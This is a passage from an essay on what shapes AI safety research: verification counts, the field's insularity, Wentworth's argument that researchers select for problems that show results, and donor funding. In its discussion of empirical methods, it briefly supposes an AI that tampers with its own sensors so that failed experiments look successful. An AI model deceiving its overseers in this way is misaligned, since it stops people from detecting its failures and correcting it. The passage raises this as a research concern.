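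None of these studies reports the share of papers on verification or on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Silva and Oduro classify verification as reliability rather than safety. They recorded whether each safety paper relied on a formal proof but did not publish the total. Roytburg and Miller count verification as safety but do not separate it from other safety work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention safety cases but do not say how many papers develop them.

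So the claim that safety researchers neglect checkable designs lacks its most basic statistic, a count of proofs. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels, and anyone could then make that count. It would still be too low, because their second step skipped every paper that the first had assigned to reliability.

Zhang's overview of 162 defense papers covers a substantial body of work on certified robustness, in which researchers prove that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. The overview found that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not scale well to larger ones. If researchers are leaving this kind of work, the scaling problem may be enough to explain why.

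### Status outside the universities

Many safety researchers care little about conferences. Until recently, most academics considered research on extreme risks from AI "very fringe," the computer scientist David Krueger told Celia Ford for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025). People who worried about those risks set up their own nonprofits, training programs and online forums.

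They also wanted to move faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Ford that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world." Conference counts therefore probably miss much of these groups' work.

Status still affects these researchers after they leave the universities. Many post their work on LessWrong, a discussion site, and some on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. New members of the Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Ford that a researcher's standing can depend on "how many Twitter likes you get."

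Ford worries mainly that the field is insular. Researchers, funders and company staff often live and work in the same few neighborhoods, and she argues that a handful of ideas can dominate such a small group. Her main example is mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what each part of a network does. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Some language researchers complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods.

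But in the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, despite the approach's popularity.

Several readers who replied on Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. One wrote that most researchers in MATS, a leading training program, publish at major conferences. Another pointed out that the field includes companies, government institutes, startups and universities. A reader who runs a safety program agreed with Ford that the community puts too much weight on fast progress within the existing approach. None of these readers gave data to support their impressions.

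Insularity can also protect unpopular ideas, as limited communication did in Zollman's model. Alignment research survived years of academic disdain partly because its supporters had their own forums and donors. The danger Ford describes comes later, when everyone in the smaller group listens to the same few people.

### Selection for projects that show results

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field works on easy problems instead of problems that matter.

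He imagines two new researchers. Alice looks for a way to make an AI reveal what it knows even when its sensors have been fooled. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He soon gets some small results, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying him.

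This process can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave. After three years, about 12 people are still working on the hard problems and 73 on the easy ones, so the easy problems have about 85% of the remaining researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter more.

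Nobody in this example is chasing status, so Wentworth's argument is partly an alternative to the prestige explanation. It is still compatible with Chlipala's idea that engineers pick hard problems to show off their talent. Chlipala had well-known problems in mind, and someone who spends months honestly trying and failing to solve an obscure problem can look much like someone who has been idle.

Wentworth also suggests that companies' commercial interests decide which ideas gain standing. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer a theory of safety that permits it. If one respected thinker says that safety is incompatible with a race and another's theory can be read as allowing a race, the company will adopt the second theory.

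His evidence comes mainly from people he has met, and he assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems. Silva and Oduro's figures allow a rough check. Agent foundations, the most theoretical of their categories, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (about 6 papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (about 8 papers). The share fell because nearly all the newcomers to the conferences worked on other topics, not because theorists left.

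Researchers have good reasons to prefer problems that produce results. Bob can run an experiment, find that a dishonest debater often fools the judge, and change his method. A theorist who makes a wrong assumption may build on it for years before discovering the mistake. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also says that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", and predicts that researchers will make these systems safe in the same way.

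Wentworth replies that learning from experiments works only for problems that the experiments can reveal. An AI that tampers with its own sensors may make a failed experiment look like a success, and then the results Bob relies on will mislead him.

It also makes sense to study the systems people use. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. Anyone who wants to prevent harm in the near term has to start with those models, even if the alternatives are more elegant. This justifies the attention that learned models receive, but it doesn't justify publishing so few papers on filters and controls, which would protect the same people.

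Wentworth's argument does not clearly favor end-to-end systems over checkable ones either. An engineer who puts a permission check around a model can measure within a week what the check blocks, so the selection Wentworth describes should reward that project as readily as Bob's.

### Whether money explains it better

Ford reports that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most independent groups depend on donors. The best-known donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI. It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. A small circle of like-minded donors also supports many of the programs that train new researchers.

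If these donors prefer some approaches, researchers will tend to follow, even if their colleagues admire other work. Money also matters in Wentworth's story, because Bob needs someone to keep paying him. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe also cited funding when they explained why academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

Companies also influence the choice of topics through internal review. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look. People avoided projects they did not expect to pass. The company was protecting its reputation with customers and regulators, which is more a commercial interest than a matter of scientific prestige.

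Money is a good explanation for the overall growth of safety research. It is harder to show that money determines the mix of approaches, because Coefficient Giving's $205 million is a total for the whole subject. Testing this would require comparing what donors spent on interpretability, control and verification with the number of people who later worked on each.

The training programs provide both money and status, and the two are hard to separate. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A place brings funding, a mentor and a credential that other researchers respect. New researchers also tend to learn their mentor's approach, so an approach with many mentors will produce more mentors, even if nobody thinks it is the best.

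Grants may be scarcer than willing researchers. According to a reader's reply to Ford, Britain's AI Security Institute offered £15 million to bring more academics into the field but could fund only half of the projects it wanted to support. The people behind the other half had already chosen to work on safety, so another £15 million would have helped them more than added prestige.
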